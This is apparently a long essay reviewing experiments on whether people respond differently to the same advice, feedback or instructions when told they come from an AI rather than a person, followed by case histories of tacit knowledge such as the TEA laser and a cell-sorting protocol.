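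People sometimes choose a person over AI even when they rate the AI's replies higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), Joshua Wenger and colleagues let participants decide whether a person or ChatGPT would reply to them. According to *The AI Empathy Paradox*, a summary of the work, participants in the four studies picked a person 57 to 62 per cent of the time, but then rated ChatGPT's replies as better. Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose human company when they wanted emotional engagement.

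Whether people know the sender may matter more than whether the sender is a machine. In *The illusion of empathy* (2025), groups of 40 people rated the authenticity of a message before and after learning who had sent it. The average fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when the sender was an AI, and from 3.80 to 2.15 when it was a stranger. When it was a friend, the average rose from 3.83 to 4.35. People who rate the same message twice can easily guess what the researchers expect, so these changes are probably exaggerated. But that can't easily explain why ratings fell about as much for a stranger as for an AI. In Rubin's studies, however, participants preferred a stranger to an AI.

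### Persuasion and factual argument

The effect of the label is smaller and less consistent when a message tries to change someone's mind with evidence. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The label attributed the message to an expert AI model for one group and to a policy expert for another, and a third group saw no label.

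On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. But the plausible range runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more, so the AI label may have reduced the message's effect by up to about 30%. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who didn't believe the label, the gap widened to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. They measured attitudes and intentions to share the message, but not whether anyone shared it.

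Readers can also think less of a source and still be willing to use its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such experiments, describes one in which participants considered a source less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were still as willing to use or share what it told them.

Other researchers have used conversations instead of fixed messages. This keeps the program the same but not the words, because each reply depends on what the participant has just written. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to name a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held, and had GPT-4o argue against it for two rounds. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, while others had been told they would talk to an "expert".

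Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in other beliefs by about 5. The drops did not differ significantly between the labels. A weakness is that only 45 per cent of the people in the "expert" group clearly took the expert for a human, while 21 per cent suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result stayed the same when Boissin and colleagues left out the people who suspected an AI.

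Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method but got a different result. Their 554 participants believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, and most of them debated it for three rounds with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The rest, a control group, talked to the program about the fire service. One group of debaters knew they were talking to an AI, while another thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by 12.9 points in the group that thought it was a person and by 7.1 points in the group that knew it was an AI, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better, because people might mind less about being corrected by a machine.

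Part of that gap may come from which participants they excluded. They removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in the human-label group, but they had no reason to remove equally suspicious people from the AI group. If those 87 had stayed and reacted as people did under the AI label, the gap would shrink from 5.9 to about 4 points. If those 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, the gap would be under 2 points.

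Ballot and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement with Boissin and colleagues. Health matters more to people than most conspiracy theories do, and people may have become warier of chatbots by the time of the later experiment. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. But participants gave those ratings after the debate, so some may have rated their partner as neutral because it had convinced them.

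None of the experiments on advice, comfort or argument observed anyone acting on an instruction. The closest behaviors they recorded were saving links and choosing between a human and an AI reply. Disclosure experiments with real customers and workers are better suited to observing such action, because those people have something at stake.

### The source as evidence of quality

A defender of the same-outcome claim can accept all these results and again reply that the label is itself information, especially for patients who can't check medical advice themselves.

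Suppose a patient thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an operation would be better for her than waiting. An adviser then recommends the operation. If the adviser picks the better option with probability $q$, whichever option that is, Bayes' rule gives:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Her old odds are 30 to 70. A recommendation from an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies them by 9, which makes 270 to 70, or a probability of 79 per cent. If the adviser is right only 60 per cent of the time, the recommendation multiplies them by 1.5, which makes 45 to 70, or 39 per cent. If the patient picks the option that is more likely to be better, she has the operation in the first case and waits in the second, after hearing the same sentence. Treating the two recommendations alike would be a mistake.

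The amount of information can be calculated in bits, as for a move in Go. If the patient starts with no view either way, the same recommendation gives her about 0.53 bits from the better adviser and 0.03 from the worse one, a difference of about 18 times.

Advisers may also have interests of their own. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the standard economic model of "cheap talk", messages that cost nothing to send and nobody can verify. Suppose a field needs between 0 and 100 kilograms of fertilizer, with every amount equally likely, and only the adviser knows how much. The adviser earns a commission and wants the farmer to use 10 kilograms more than the field needs.

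The farmer can't trust exact figures from this adviser, because the adviser would add 10 kilograms to every one. But the farmer can believe a vaguer message. The adviser says "a little" if the field needs less than 30 kilograms and "a lot" if it needs more, and the farmer uses the middle of the range, 15 or 65. When the field needs exactly 30, the adviser would like the farmer to use 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65, so the adviser gains nothing by lying. If the adviser wanted an extra 25 kilograms or more, the farmer could learn nothing from any message. If the adviser were disinterested, the farmer could believe an exact figure.

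The calculation would be the same whether the adviser in this example was a salesman or a fertilizer company's chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that people who had been warned that a language model was politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive and less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. The stronger warning reduced perceived persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations.

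### Does the reply save the claim?

The reply is useful only if it makes predictions, since otherwise a defender could use it to explain away any result. It predicts that labels should matter less when readers can judge the content for themselves, and the evidence partly supports this. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, the label didn't affect how easy readers found the advice to understand, which they can judge for themselves. In the data from Yin and colleagues, the label affected ratings of accuracy about a third as much as feelings of connection, and people know best whether a reply has described their situation correctly. Gallegos and colleagues, whose messages gave evidence, found no clear effect of the label.

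If the reply is right, labels should also matter less when they imply equal competence. Gallegos and colleagues called both of their sources experts, whereas Reis and colleagues compared a licensed doctor with a chatbot that had no stated qualifications. Readers who preferred the doctor may have been responding to the licence rather than to the doctor being human.

Other results fit this reply badly. Ballot and colleagues found that all three human labels worked better than the AI label, even though one of them was a student, who is not an obvious authority on COVID-19. A doctor's revisions should also have raised the chatbot's ratings, but they did not. A better test would give readers the same track record for both sources, say 90 correct recommendations out of 100, and measure whether they follow the advice. If a gap remained, readers would be responding to something other than reliability,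 and the reply would fail for that kind of advice.

For advice, the reply does rescue a version of the claim: the same words have the same effect if the receiver knows that their sources are equally reliable and equally disinterested. This version is testable, but it is narrower than Growiec's because it depends on what receivers believe as well as on what the instructions contain. For example, advice from a program that has just become as good as a doctor will have less effect than the doctor's advice until patients learn that the program has improved.

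That delay does less damage to Growiec's economics than it may seem to. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients follow a doctor's recommendation and 70 follow the same recommendation from a program. Each of the program's recommendations is then worth 70/80 of a doctor's, and the total effect of $p$ recommendations from doctors and $m$ from programs is proportional to:

$$p + 0.875\,m$$

This is still a sum, because distrust has the same effect as using a slower machine. It changes the rate at which programs replace doctors, but they remain perfect substitutes. They would become complements if patients trusted a program only when a doctor had approved its advice, for the same reason as in the translation firm. The ratings that Reis and colleagues collected for the doctor-revised chatbot show no sign of this.

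The reply is weaker for emotional support. Anat Perry, one of the researchers on the Rubin studies, argues in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) that sympathy from a person changes what we expect of them, including how close they will be to us and whether they will be there later. Her 2026 conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, describes sympathy as a "costly signal" and reports experiments in which people felt more empathy and support when they thought a human had put in more effort. Someone who didn't care about a friend would be unlikely to spend half an hour writing them a letter, but a program can write the same letter to a thousand people in that time.

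If she is right, no track record will close the gap, because part of what the reader wants to know from the source is that a particular person took the trouble to write, not whether the words are accurate. A machine can't truthfully supply that, just as it can't supply a surgeon's name on a plan, so the coverage condition fails even if the same-outcome claim holds. How much this limits substitution depends on who would otherwise have written. A friend's message conveys much more about the future of a friendship than a stranger's does, which may be why Bing Chat's truthfully labelled replies did about as well as those of other participants.

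## Field experiments in firms: the same job instructions given by a person or by a machine

In a working firm, researchers can observe whether people carry out an instruction, such as whether a warehouse worker collects the goods on a list or a borrower pays. The experiments on written advice mostly couldn't measure this. But firms seldom keep the wording the same when they replace a person with a machine. The machine usually also writes, speaks or chooses differently, so the result combines the effect of the instructions' source with the effect of their content. Only the effect of the source tests the same-outcome claim.

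### Perceived fairness

The experiment with the most closely matched instructions took place in an Alibaba warehouse, where workers collect goods from pick lists. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, had some workers receive their lists from a machine and others from a person. According to the Olin Blog, which reports data on 4,486 lists, the person secretly followed the same algorithm as the machine, so only the workers' beliefs about where the lists came from differed.

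Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that workers who got their lists from the machine were between 15.56 and 17.86 per cent more efficient. They also thought the assignment was fairer, and Bai attributes the gain in efficiency to this. A worker who gets a heavy list from a supervisor may suspect that the supervisor gave a friend a lighter one, but would see the same list from a machine as bad luck.

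This result counts against the same-outcome claim, although here the machine is the better source of instructions. Perceived fairness, like distrust, changes only the rate at which machines replace people, so it does little to undermine Growiec's plus sign. However, workers who collected a list from a person also met that person, whose manner may have affected their work.

The result probably depends on what workers think of their supervisors. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reviews conflicting studies of AI management, some of which found that people see it as less respectful or empathetic. It notes that workers value a machine's impartiality particularly when they expect human managers to be biased. In a warehouse with a well-liked supervisor, the machine's advantage might disappear.

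*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which an algorithm made different choices from managers. Peru's environmental enforcement agency had a backlog of legal cases against companies, which its managers assigned to analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León randomly assigned some analysts to keep receiving cases from managers and others to receive lists from an optimization program. They tracked 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The program reduced the share of cases finished on time by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 40 per cent. Fines and appeals did not change detectably.

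Ferreira and Cermeño León trace the loss to the lists themselves rather than to resistance to being managed by a machine. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and they knew who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure. The program's data included none of this, and the agency ran the program before it had hired 34 of the analysts. The loss is therefore a failure of the coverage condition, at least for that program, and isn't evidence of how analysts would have treated a manager's list labeled as a machine's.

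The same program also suggested completion dates, which the researchers showed for a random selection of cases. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly among cases that managers had assigned. Machine instructions therefore helped most when a person had chosen who should do what, as one would expect if the person and the machine contribute different parts of the task.

### Trust, and fear for one's job

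In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) separated the content of feedback from its stated source. They studied the call centre of a large Asian lender, where staff phone people who have fallen behind on small loans. For a month, 265 new employees received a daily email that quoted their mistakes on calls and recommended better wording from the company's knowledge bank. An AI system wrote the emails for half of the employees and experienced managers wrote them for the rest. Independently of who wrote the emails, the firm told each employee that the feedback came from a manager or from the AI.

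The managers didn't know which label their emails would carry, so they couldn't put less effort into one group's emails. The AI could have reviewed far more calls, but the firm limited it to five per employee per day, the same number as the managers. Each employee made 100 calls a day to a random list of customers. The table shows the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency.

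| | Staff told that a manager wrote it | Staff told that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrote the feedback** | 11,882 | 11,212 |
| **A manager wrote the feedback** | 10,489 | 9,994 |

AI-written feedback raised collections by 12.9 per cent compared with human-written feedback, averaged across labels, but labelling feedback as AI-written lowered them by 5.4 per cent, averaged across writers. A firm that labelled its feedback truthfully would raise collections from 10,489 to 11,212, or 6.9 per cent, by switching from human to AI feedback, so disclosure would lose it nearly half of the gain that the AI's better feedback could have brought.

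Each email dealt with one employee's calls, so the wording differed between labels, but random assignment makes the emails alike on average. The experiment is the clearest evidence from a workplace that a machine label can make instructions less effective. The loss from the AI label was proportionally similar for feedback written by the AI (5.6 per cent) and by managers (4.7 per cent), which suggests that staff gave less weight to any feedback labelled as AI.

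Why they did so is less certain. In a survey after the experiment, employees who thought the feedback came from AI trusted its quality less and were more afraid of losing their jobs to AI. The statistical evidence was much stronger for the difference in fear. The two causes call for different remedies, because a record of accurate feedback should reassure someone who doubts the program but could alarm someone who expects to be replaced by it. Tong and colleagues call their analysis of these causes suggestive, because they randomly assigned what employees were told about the source of the feedback, but not employees' trust or fear.

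They also report that staff learned more from the AI's feedback than from managers', measured by how many of their first-week mistakes they had corrected by the fourth week. That measure favours the AI, which gave staff more to correct by flagging about 24 mistakes per email to the managers' 11. It works better for comparing employees who all received the AI's feedback but had different beliefs about who wrote it. Those who thought a manager had written it corrected about 18 mistakes, while those who knew it came from the AI corrected about 14.

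The results are also unusually regular. An employee's earlier collections, who or what wrote the feedback, and a few personal details account for 96 per cent of the variation in how much employees collected, even though each phoned a random set of debtors. An independent replication would therefore be especially useful.

The label did less damage among employees who had been at the firm longer, though the longest-serving employee in the experiment had been there for only seven months. Tong and colleagues suggest using AI feedback for veterans and human managers for novices, but the experiment included no veterans.

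### Willingness to listen

Customers can react more strongly than employees because they can hang up. *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, *Marketing Science*, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. The calls were highly structured, so chatbots and salespeople followed much the same course. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

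The relevant comparison is between the two versions of the chatbot, since the program was the same and the only difference was whether customers were told they were talking to a machine. But customers who were told were curt, and their calls were much shorter, so many of them heard less of the offer. They also thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the chatbot's identity later softened the effect. By then customers have heard how the caller answers questions, which fits the view that people judge quality by a source label until they have better evidence. An early announcement may also lead customers to decide that the call isn't worth taking, whatever the quality of the caller. The chatbots are now very old technology, so the 79.7 per cent figure shouldn't be treated as a forecast for today's voice programs. The experiment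 remains important because it shows that a machine can match a skilled person at a task and still lose most of the sales once people know it is a machine.

### Willingness to pay, and promises to a machine

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines debt collection, where callers make a request that people would rather refuse. A Chinese online lender used both AI and human callers to chase late payments. In a random sample of borrowers who were late for the second time, people made all the calls to half. AI called the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people took over on the sixth.

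On the first day of calls, AI collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue payment than people did, or a third less. By the fifth day the gap was 12 points. The gap shrank to 2 points within a few days of people taking over the calls, but after a year the borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid about 1 per cent less. They were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

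The AI and the human callers worked from very different scripts. Borrowers could easily recognize the AI's synthetic voice. The AI sorted their replies into seven categories, gave a set kind of response to each, and ended the call when a reply fitted none of them. Human callers had templates but could ignore them. They phoned 29 per cent more often than the AI did on the first day, and earned more when they collected more. Until the lender changed its rules in April 2022, they also phoned borrowers' relatives and colleagues more often than the AI did in the first few days.

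Choi and colleagues could rule out some of these explanations. AI did much worse even on the first day, when hardly anyone called relatives, and the time between calls explains only about 1.7 of the 9 points. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on AI within ten seconds, so refusal to talk to a machine doesn't explain the deficit. But first conversations with AI lasted 28 seconds on average, about half as long as those with people after adjusting for the time of day, so the AI may simply have been a worse negotiator.

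Both human and AI callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. Choi and colleagues found that about 44 per cent promised the AI, 21 percentage points fewer than promised a person. Promises to the AI also predicted payment less well. Borrowers who promised a person were 25 points more likely to pay the same day than those who spoke to a person without promising. For the AI, the difference was only 13 points, even though it asked for payment on the day of the call and a person would accept a promise to pay the next day.

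Some of those promises never happened. When an assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as containing a promise, only 84 did, and there were another five promises among 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as having none. If borrowers in the wrong pile paid at the same rate as others who had really promised, or really hadn't, the AI's true difference would be:

$$\frac{13}{0.84-0.05} \approx 16 \text{ points}$$

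That is still well below 25. The lender's human callers earned around 5,000 yuan a month and were fined 300 for recording a false promise, so their records were probably more reliable.

Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine. If that is right, Growiec's framework has no obvious place for this effect. A human and a machine caller may give the borrower the same information, but a promise also needs someone to whom the borrower feels bound, which is neither an action nor an instruction. The difference is more striking because the borrower owes the money to the lender in both cases.

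The data don't establish this, because borrowers chose whether to promise. A skilled caller might help a hesitant borrower work out where the money will come from, which would make the promise more realistic rather than more binding. A cleaner experiment would have the human and the machine use the same words and deadline, and ask only a random half of borrowers for a promise. Researchers could then compare the effect of asking between the human and the machine.

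It is unclear whether the lasting damage came from the machine itself or just from a very ineffective first few days. To check whether any poor start would have the same effect, Choi and colleagues examined borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced caller. Those borrowers also paid less at first, by 1.5 and 1.1 points respectively, but soon caught up. However, the AI's lasting gap is only about 6 per cent of its gap on the fifth day. The same fraction of a 1.5-point shortfall would be less than a tenth of a point, which would be very hard to detect. The comparison therefore can't rule out the poor start as the cause, as Choi and colleagues partly concede.

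Another pair of field experiments in loan collection had the opposite result. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports that AI collected 49 to 94 per cent more than human workers when the emotion it displayed suited the situation. Borrowers in those experiments weren't told that the caller was AI. Disclosure may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because they used different programs, and the one that did well could vary its tone. Together, the studies do rule out the general claim that machines are bad at collecting debts.

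Even the weak AI callers replaced some human work. When a 2021 upgrade raised the AI's collections in the first days by 3 points, the people who took over on the sixth day collected 3 points less, because fewer easy cases remained. The AI and human callers were substitutes in this sense, although borrowers did not treat them alike.

### Job interviews

In a large hiring experiment, an AI voice agent did better than the human recruiters it replaced as interviewers. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the AI agent, or a choice between the two. The agent used the same interview guide as the recruiters, with the same topics in the same order, and told applicants at the start that it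 was an AI. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and decided whom to hire.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 per cent received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a recruiter, although recruiters at the firm had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 per cent more likely to be hired and still in the job after a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired from this group were no less productive.

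The human and AI interviewers used the same guide, but their questions differed because both could tailor their follow-ups. The AI's interviews were comprehensive slightly more often, 42 per cent of the time against 39. In the later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's advantage to consistency. Dozens of recruiters each conduct interviews a little differently, which makes answers harder to compare, and the AI reduces this variation. Using identical copies of one interviewer is therefore helpful here, although it is a weakness on a panel of judges.

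Some of the gain in offers may have come from how recruiters reviewed the interviews. They had conducted the human-led interviews they judged, but had taken no part in the AI-led ones. They gave the AI's interviews higher scores but relied on those scores less, and on language tests more. Some recruiters would have had to judge interviews conducted by a colleague to separate the AI's effect from the effect of reviewing someone else's work. More lenient reviewing alone would not easily explain the retention figures, because it should have let in weaker candidates, yet those who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6 per cent more likely to still be employed after a month.

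Applicants mostly didn't mind being interviewed by the AI. Of those with a choice, 78 per cent picked it, and the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm. However, applicants found the AI less natural, and 5 per cent of its interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98 to 3.30 per cent with the AI. The warehouse workers similarly believed that an algorithm has no favourites. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, so some may have chosen it because they hoped for easier treatment.

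The applicants also knew that a person would make the decision, which may have mattered. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, describes two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the organization if a human manager then reviewed the rejection. People who are willing to answer a machine's questions may still object to it making the decision. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the experiment, although the firm had no part in the analysis.

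Aka and Palikot (2025), in *Better Together*, report two further field experiments in which recruiters used AI interviews to help shortlist candidates. These candidates passed a final human interview more often than those shortlisted from CVs alone, by 17.5 and 20 percentage points, although both estimates are imprecise. The final interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been shortlisted. The experiments show that an AI interview is better than none, but not how it compares with the same interview by a person.

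### Do the reactions last?

Most of these experiments were too short to show whether people get used to machines. The call centre experiment lasted a month, and the sales customers received a single call. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure did less harm among customers who had used AI before, which may mean that aversion fades with experience. But people who dislike machines tend to avoid them, so the experienced customers may have disliked them less to begin with.

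Reactions that favour machines could fade too. The pickers believed the algorithm was fair, but they hadn't had years to notice who kept getting the heavy lists. Employees who find out that their firm puts managers' names on a program's feedback may stop believing the label, whether it names a manager or a program.

The people in these studies were also mostly young and often new to the work. The call-centre staff were 20 on average, and the borrowers who were late repaying were 27. The technology varied even more than the settings did. Only the interviewing programs are known to have used large language models to hold a conversation. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. Better programs, greater familiarity with the technology and an easier task could each explain this preference.

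In their randomized experiment, Choi and colleagues followed borrowers for a year, longer than anyone else, but AI called those borrowers for only four days. To find out whether reactions fade, a firm would have to use the same machine to call the same people for many months and keep varying what it told them about the caller.

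## Case histories: what written instructions leave out

Growiec's claim about instructions applies only when their "actual information content" is the same. Most of the experiments with source labels gave similar readers the same words and varied the supposed author. But a skilled reader may be able to finish a job from written instructions that a novice can't follow. The content of an instruction therefore seems to depend partly on who or what has to carry it out.

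### Information and the reader

In 1948 Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, proposed measuring information by how far a message narrows down the possibilities. A message that picks out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities carries 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Shannon deliberately left meaning out, because a telephone line has to carry a recipe and a string of random letters equally well. By his measure, the random letters carry more information than a recipe of the same length, because each letter is harder to predict.

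A cook cares about how much doubt remains about what to do after reading the recipe. Shannon's mathematics can express this too, provided the formula includes what the reader already knows:

$$\text{content for this reader} = U(W \mid B) - U(W \mid B, T)$$

Here $W$ is the method that works for the job, $B$ is the reader's background knowledge, $T$ is the text, and $U$ is the remaining uncertainty about $W$, in bits.

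Suppose a machine has ten on-off switches and only one combination starts it. The manual gives the positions of six switches and says to set the other four "in the usual way". A novice who reads it gains six bits of information and still has 16 combinations to try. A technician who knows the usual way gains all ten bits and can start the machine. Before reading the manual, she knew no more than the novice about which combination would work, because she couldn't know whether the usual way applied.

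Growiec needs this reader-dependent measure because instructions that nobody can carry out produce nothing. But under this measure, two messages can have the same content for one worker and different content for another. Identical wording is a fair standard only when the readers are alike, as they were in the experiments that assigned labels at random.

What the technician has and the manual lacks is often tacit knowledge, an idea that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it for scientists as knowledge or ability that they can pass on by personal contact but cannot put, or have not put, into formulae, diagrams or words. He distinguishes five kinds:

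| Kind | Why the instructions lack it |
|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realize the reader needs telling, and the reader doesn't know what to ask |
| Ostensive | Pointing, showing or feeling conveys it, but words and pictures don't |
| Unrecognized | The expert does it without knowing that it matters |
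| Uncognized | People do it without knowing how, as when they form sentences in their native language |

A longer article would remove the first of these obstacles, and better science might remove the fourth. No article could convey ostensive knowledge, which requires a demonstration. Collins leaves open whether anyone will ever be able to explain uncognized knowledge.

### Skill and the body

Some critics object to dividing a worker into hardware and software at all. In *The hardware is the software*, Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) argue that human brains and bodies don't run software, because how they work follows from the physics of their materials. Sending signals around the brain, for example, uses nearly 35 times as much energy as computing does, so methods that suit a brain may not suit a chip.

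Laydevant and colleagues, who are engineers, conclude that designers of brain-inspired chips shouldn't force electronics to imitate neurons. They also expect some principles of intelligence to work on any hardware. One of their examples supports Growiec, because only the moves count in chess. The computer Deep Blue competed with people using a method that suited its chips and had little in common with how a brain works.

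Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, contrasts computers with living cells. Engineers separate a computer's program from its machinery as cleanly as they can, so that one machine can run any program. A living cell has no such separation. Its genes describe the enzymes that read them, but those enzymes work only once they have folded into shape. The folding depends on conditions throughout the cell that the genes don't specify. Jaeger concludes that algorithms can mimic reasoning, problem-solving and some learning, but can't set their own goals, use common sense or cope with ill-defined situations. He thinks the same limits apply to a robot controlled by a digital computer.

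Growiec could accept all of the biology and keep his categories, because they divide contributions to production, just as a farmer can record wool and meat separately although the same sheep grows both. Jaeger's list of what algorithms can't do is a forecast about the coverage condition, which people can test by giving programs ill-defined jobs.

The objection is stronger against the way Growiec's formula lets a firm replace one input at a time. The formula adds machines and human muscle together, which assumes that a person's judgment works as well with a motor as with her own arm. That seems to hold for a surgeon at a console, but a machinist who judges a cut by the resistance in a handwheel loses that signal when a motor turns the wheel. Replacing only her muscles makes her instructions worse, even though a machine with its own sensors might replace her altogether. Embodied skill can therefore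 make it hard to combine people and machines within a task, even if neither is indispensable.

Polanyi's best-known example is cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards that side, along a curve whose radius depends on her speed $v$ and the angle $\theta$ at which she is tipping:

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\theta}$$

Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and it wouldn't help a learner, who can't measure the angle and do the calculation in time to stay upright. Polanyi took this to show that the rule can't replace the skill. But a control program with a tilt sensor and a motor can apply the rule directly, so a skill that its owner can't explain may still have a description that someone or something else can use.

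The main reply on Growiec's behalf is that what nobody wrote down is still information, and a machine can learn it from data or from recordings of movement. The economist David Autor made a related point in 2014, describing two ways around what he called Polanyi's paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the job no longer needs the skill, or a machine can infer the rule from examples.

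Language models are strong evidence that programs can learn abilities from examples. Collins wrote in 2001 that people can pass on abilities such as forming acceptable sentences "only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation". Programs now form such sentences after training on text, and nobody had to state the rules first.

Collins later put more weight on knowledge that belongs to a society instead of a person. In a review of Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Taber (2013) writes that Collins compares the people in a society to the neurons in one brain, and uses this shared knowledge to explain what people can do and machines can't. Text records a good deal of what a society knows, which may be why language models have learned so much of it. Customs change, though, so if a program stops learning, its knowledge of them will slowly become outdated.

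### A laser built from published instructions

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Other groups had reached only about half an atmosphere. At higher pressures electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc, whereas a laser needs an even discharge. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to build up. They sent the current across the beam instead of along it, hence the name "transversely excited atmospheric", or TEA, laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

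Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. Nobody he interviewed had succeeded using written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

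Collins described one cause in an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are. People working from the diagram naturally left the heavy capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse, on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then so long that its inductance, or opposition to sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have copied the metal frame that held the capacitor up next to the electrode.

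This piece of tacit knowledge was ordinary information that anyone could have printed in a short sentence, "Mount the capacitor close to the top electrode," which supports the reply. But somebody first had to recognize that the distance mattered, and the experts didn't fully understand their own machines. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how a later version worked. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why it failed, and gave up. Copying everything visible is reasonable when nobody knows which details matter, but it doesn't always work.

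The instructions could also be stricter than necessary. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes without stating how much error was acceptable, and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. One group found them impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

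Scientists left some information out deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that scientists publish enough to show that they have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Another scientist said that he told visitors the truth "but not the whole truth". These omissions came from competition between laboratories, so they are not evidence that the missing information could not be put into words. Collins also grants that somebody might succeed from print alone. One later article gave scale drawings, tool designs and part numbers, yet the American group that tried to follow it began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances.

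The history fits poorly with Growiec's assumption that any number of people can use the same instructions at once, because knowledge that spreads through visits can't be shared that way. One of the laser's inventors calculated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that the demands on his time stopped his own development work for a full year. Putting a skill into a program removes this bottleneck, and hardware can do the same. Two Canadian firms began manufacturing the laser, and a British laboratory that had tried and failed to build one was able to buy one without learning how to build it.

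Personal contact can also convince people that a result is possible. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported for 20 years that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck. Western laboratories couldn't get nearly such good measurements until the summer of 1999, when a Russian scientist worked alongside a group in Glasgow. According to Collins, the Glasgow scientists had come to believe the Russian results in the summer of 1998, after only a few days in Moscow and without seeing a successful measurement. The same Russian scientist then spent a week in Glasgow and left a crystal behind. The group still believed him even after he admitted that the crystal was worse than he had said.

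Their trust mattered because each failure gave them a reason to stop. They would probably have given up sooner if the same written method had come from a source they distrusted. This resembles the effect of source labels on medical advice, except that here the source influenced how long people kept trying.

### One cell-sorting protocol in two laboratories

Mina Bissell's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a group in Boston were studying human breast tissue together. *The Agitation* (2019), a narrative about two such laboratories in California and Massachusetts, says that each laboratory prepared its own cells because one planned to break them open and the other needed them whole. Both had to separate the tissue into single cells and sort them by type, using a machine that detects fluorescent markers.

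William Hines, Bissell and colleagues used the same tissues and the same protocol but got different results from one another. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible Research* (2014), they spent a year checking every part of the process before finding that they had been stirring the tissue at different speeds while it broke down. They published the story that year as *Sorting Out the FACS*.

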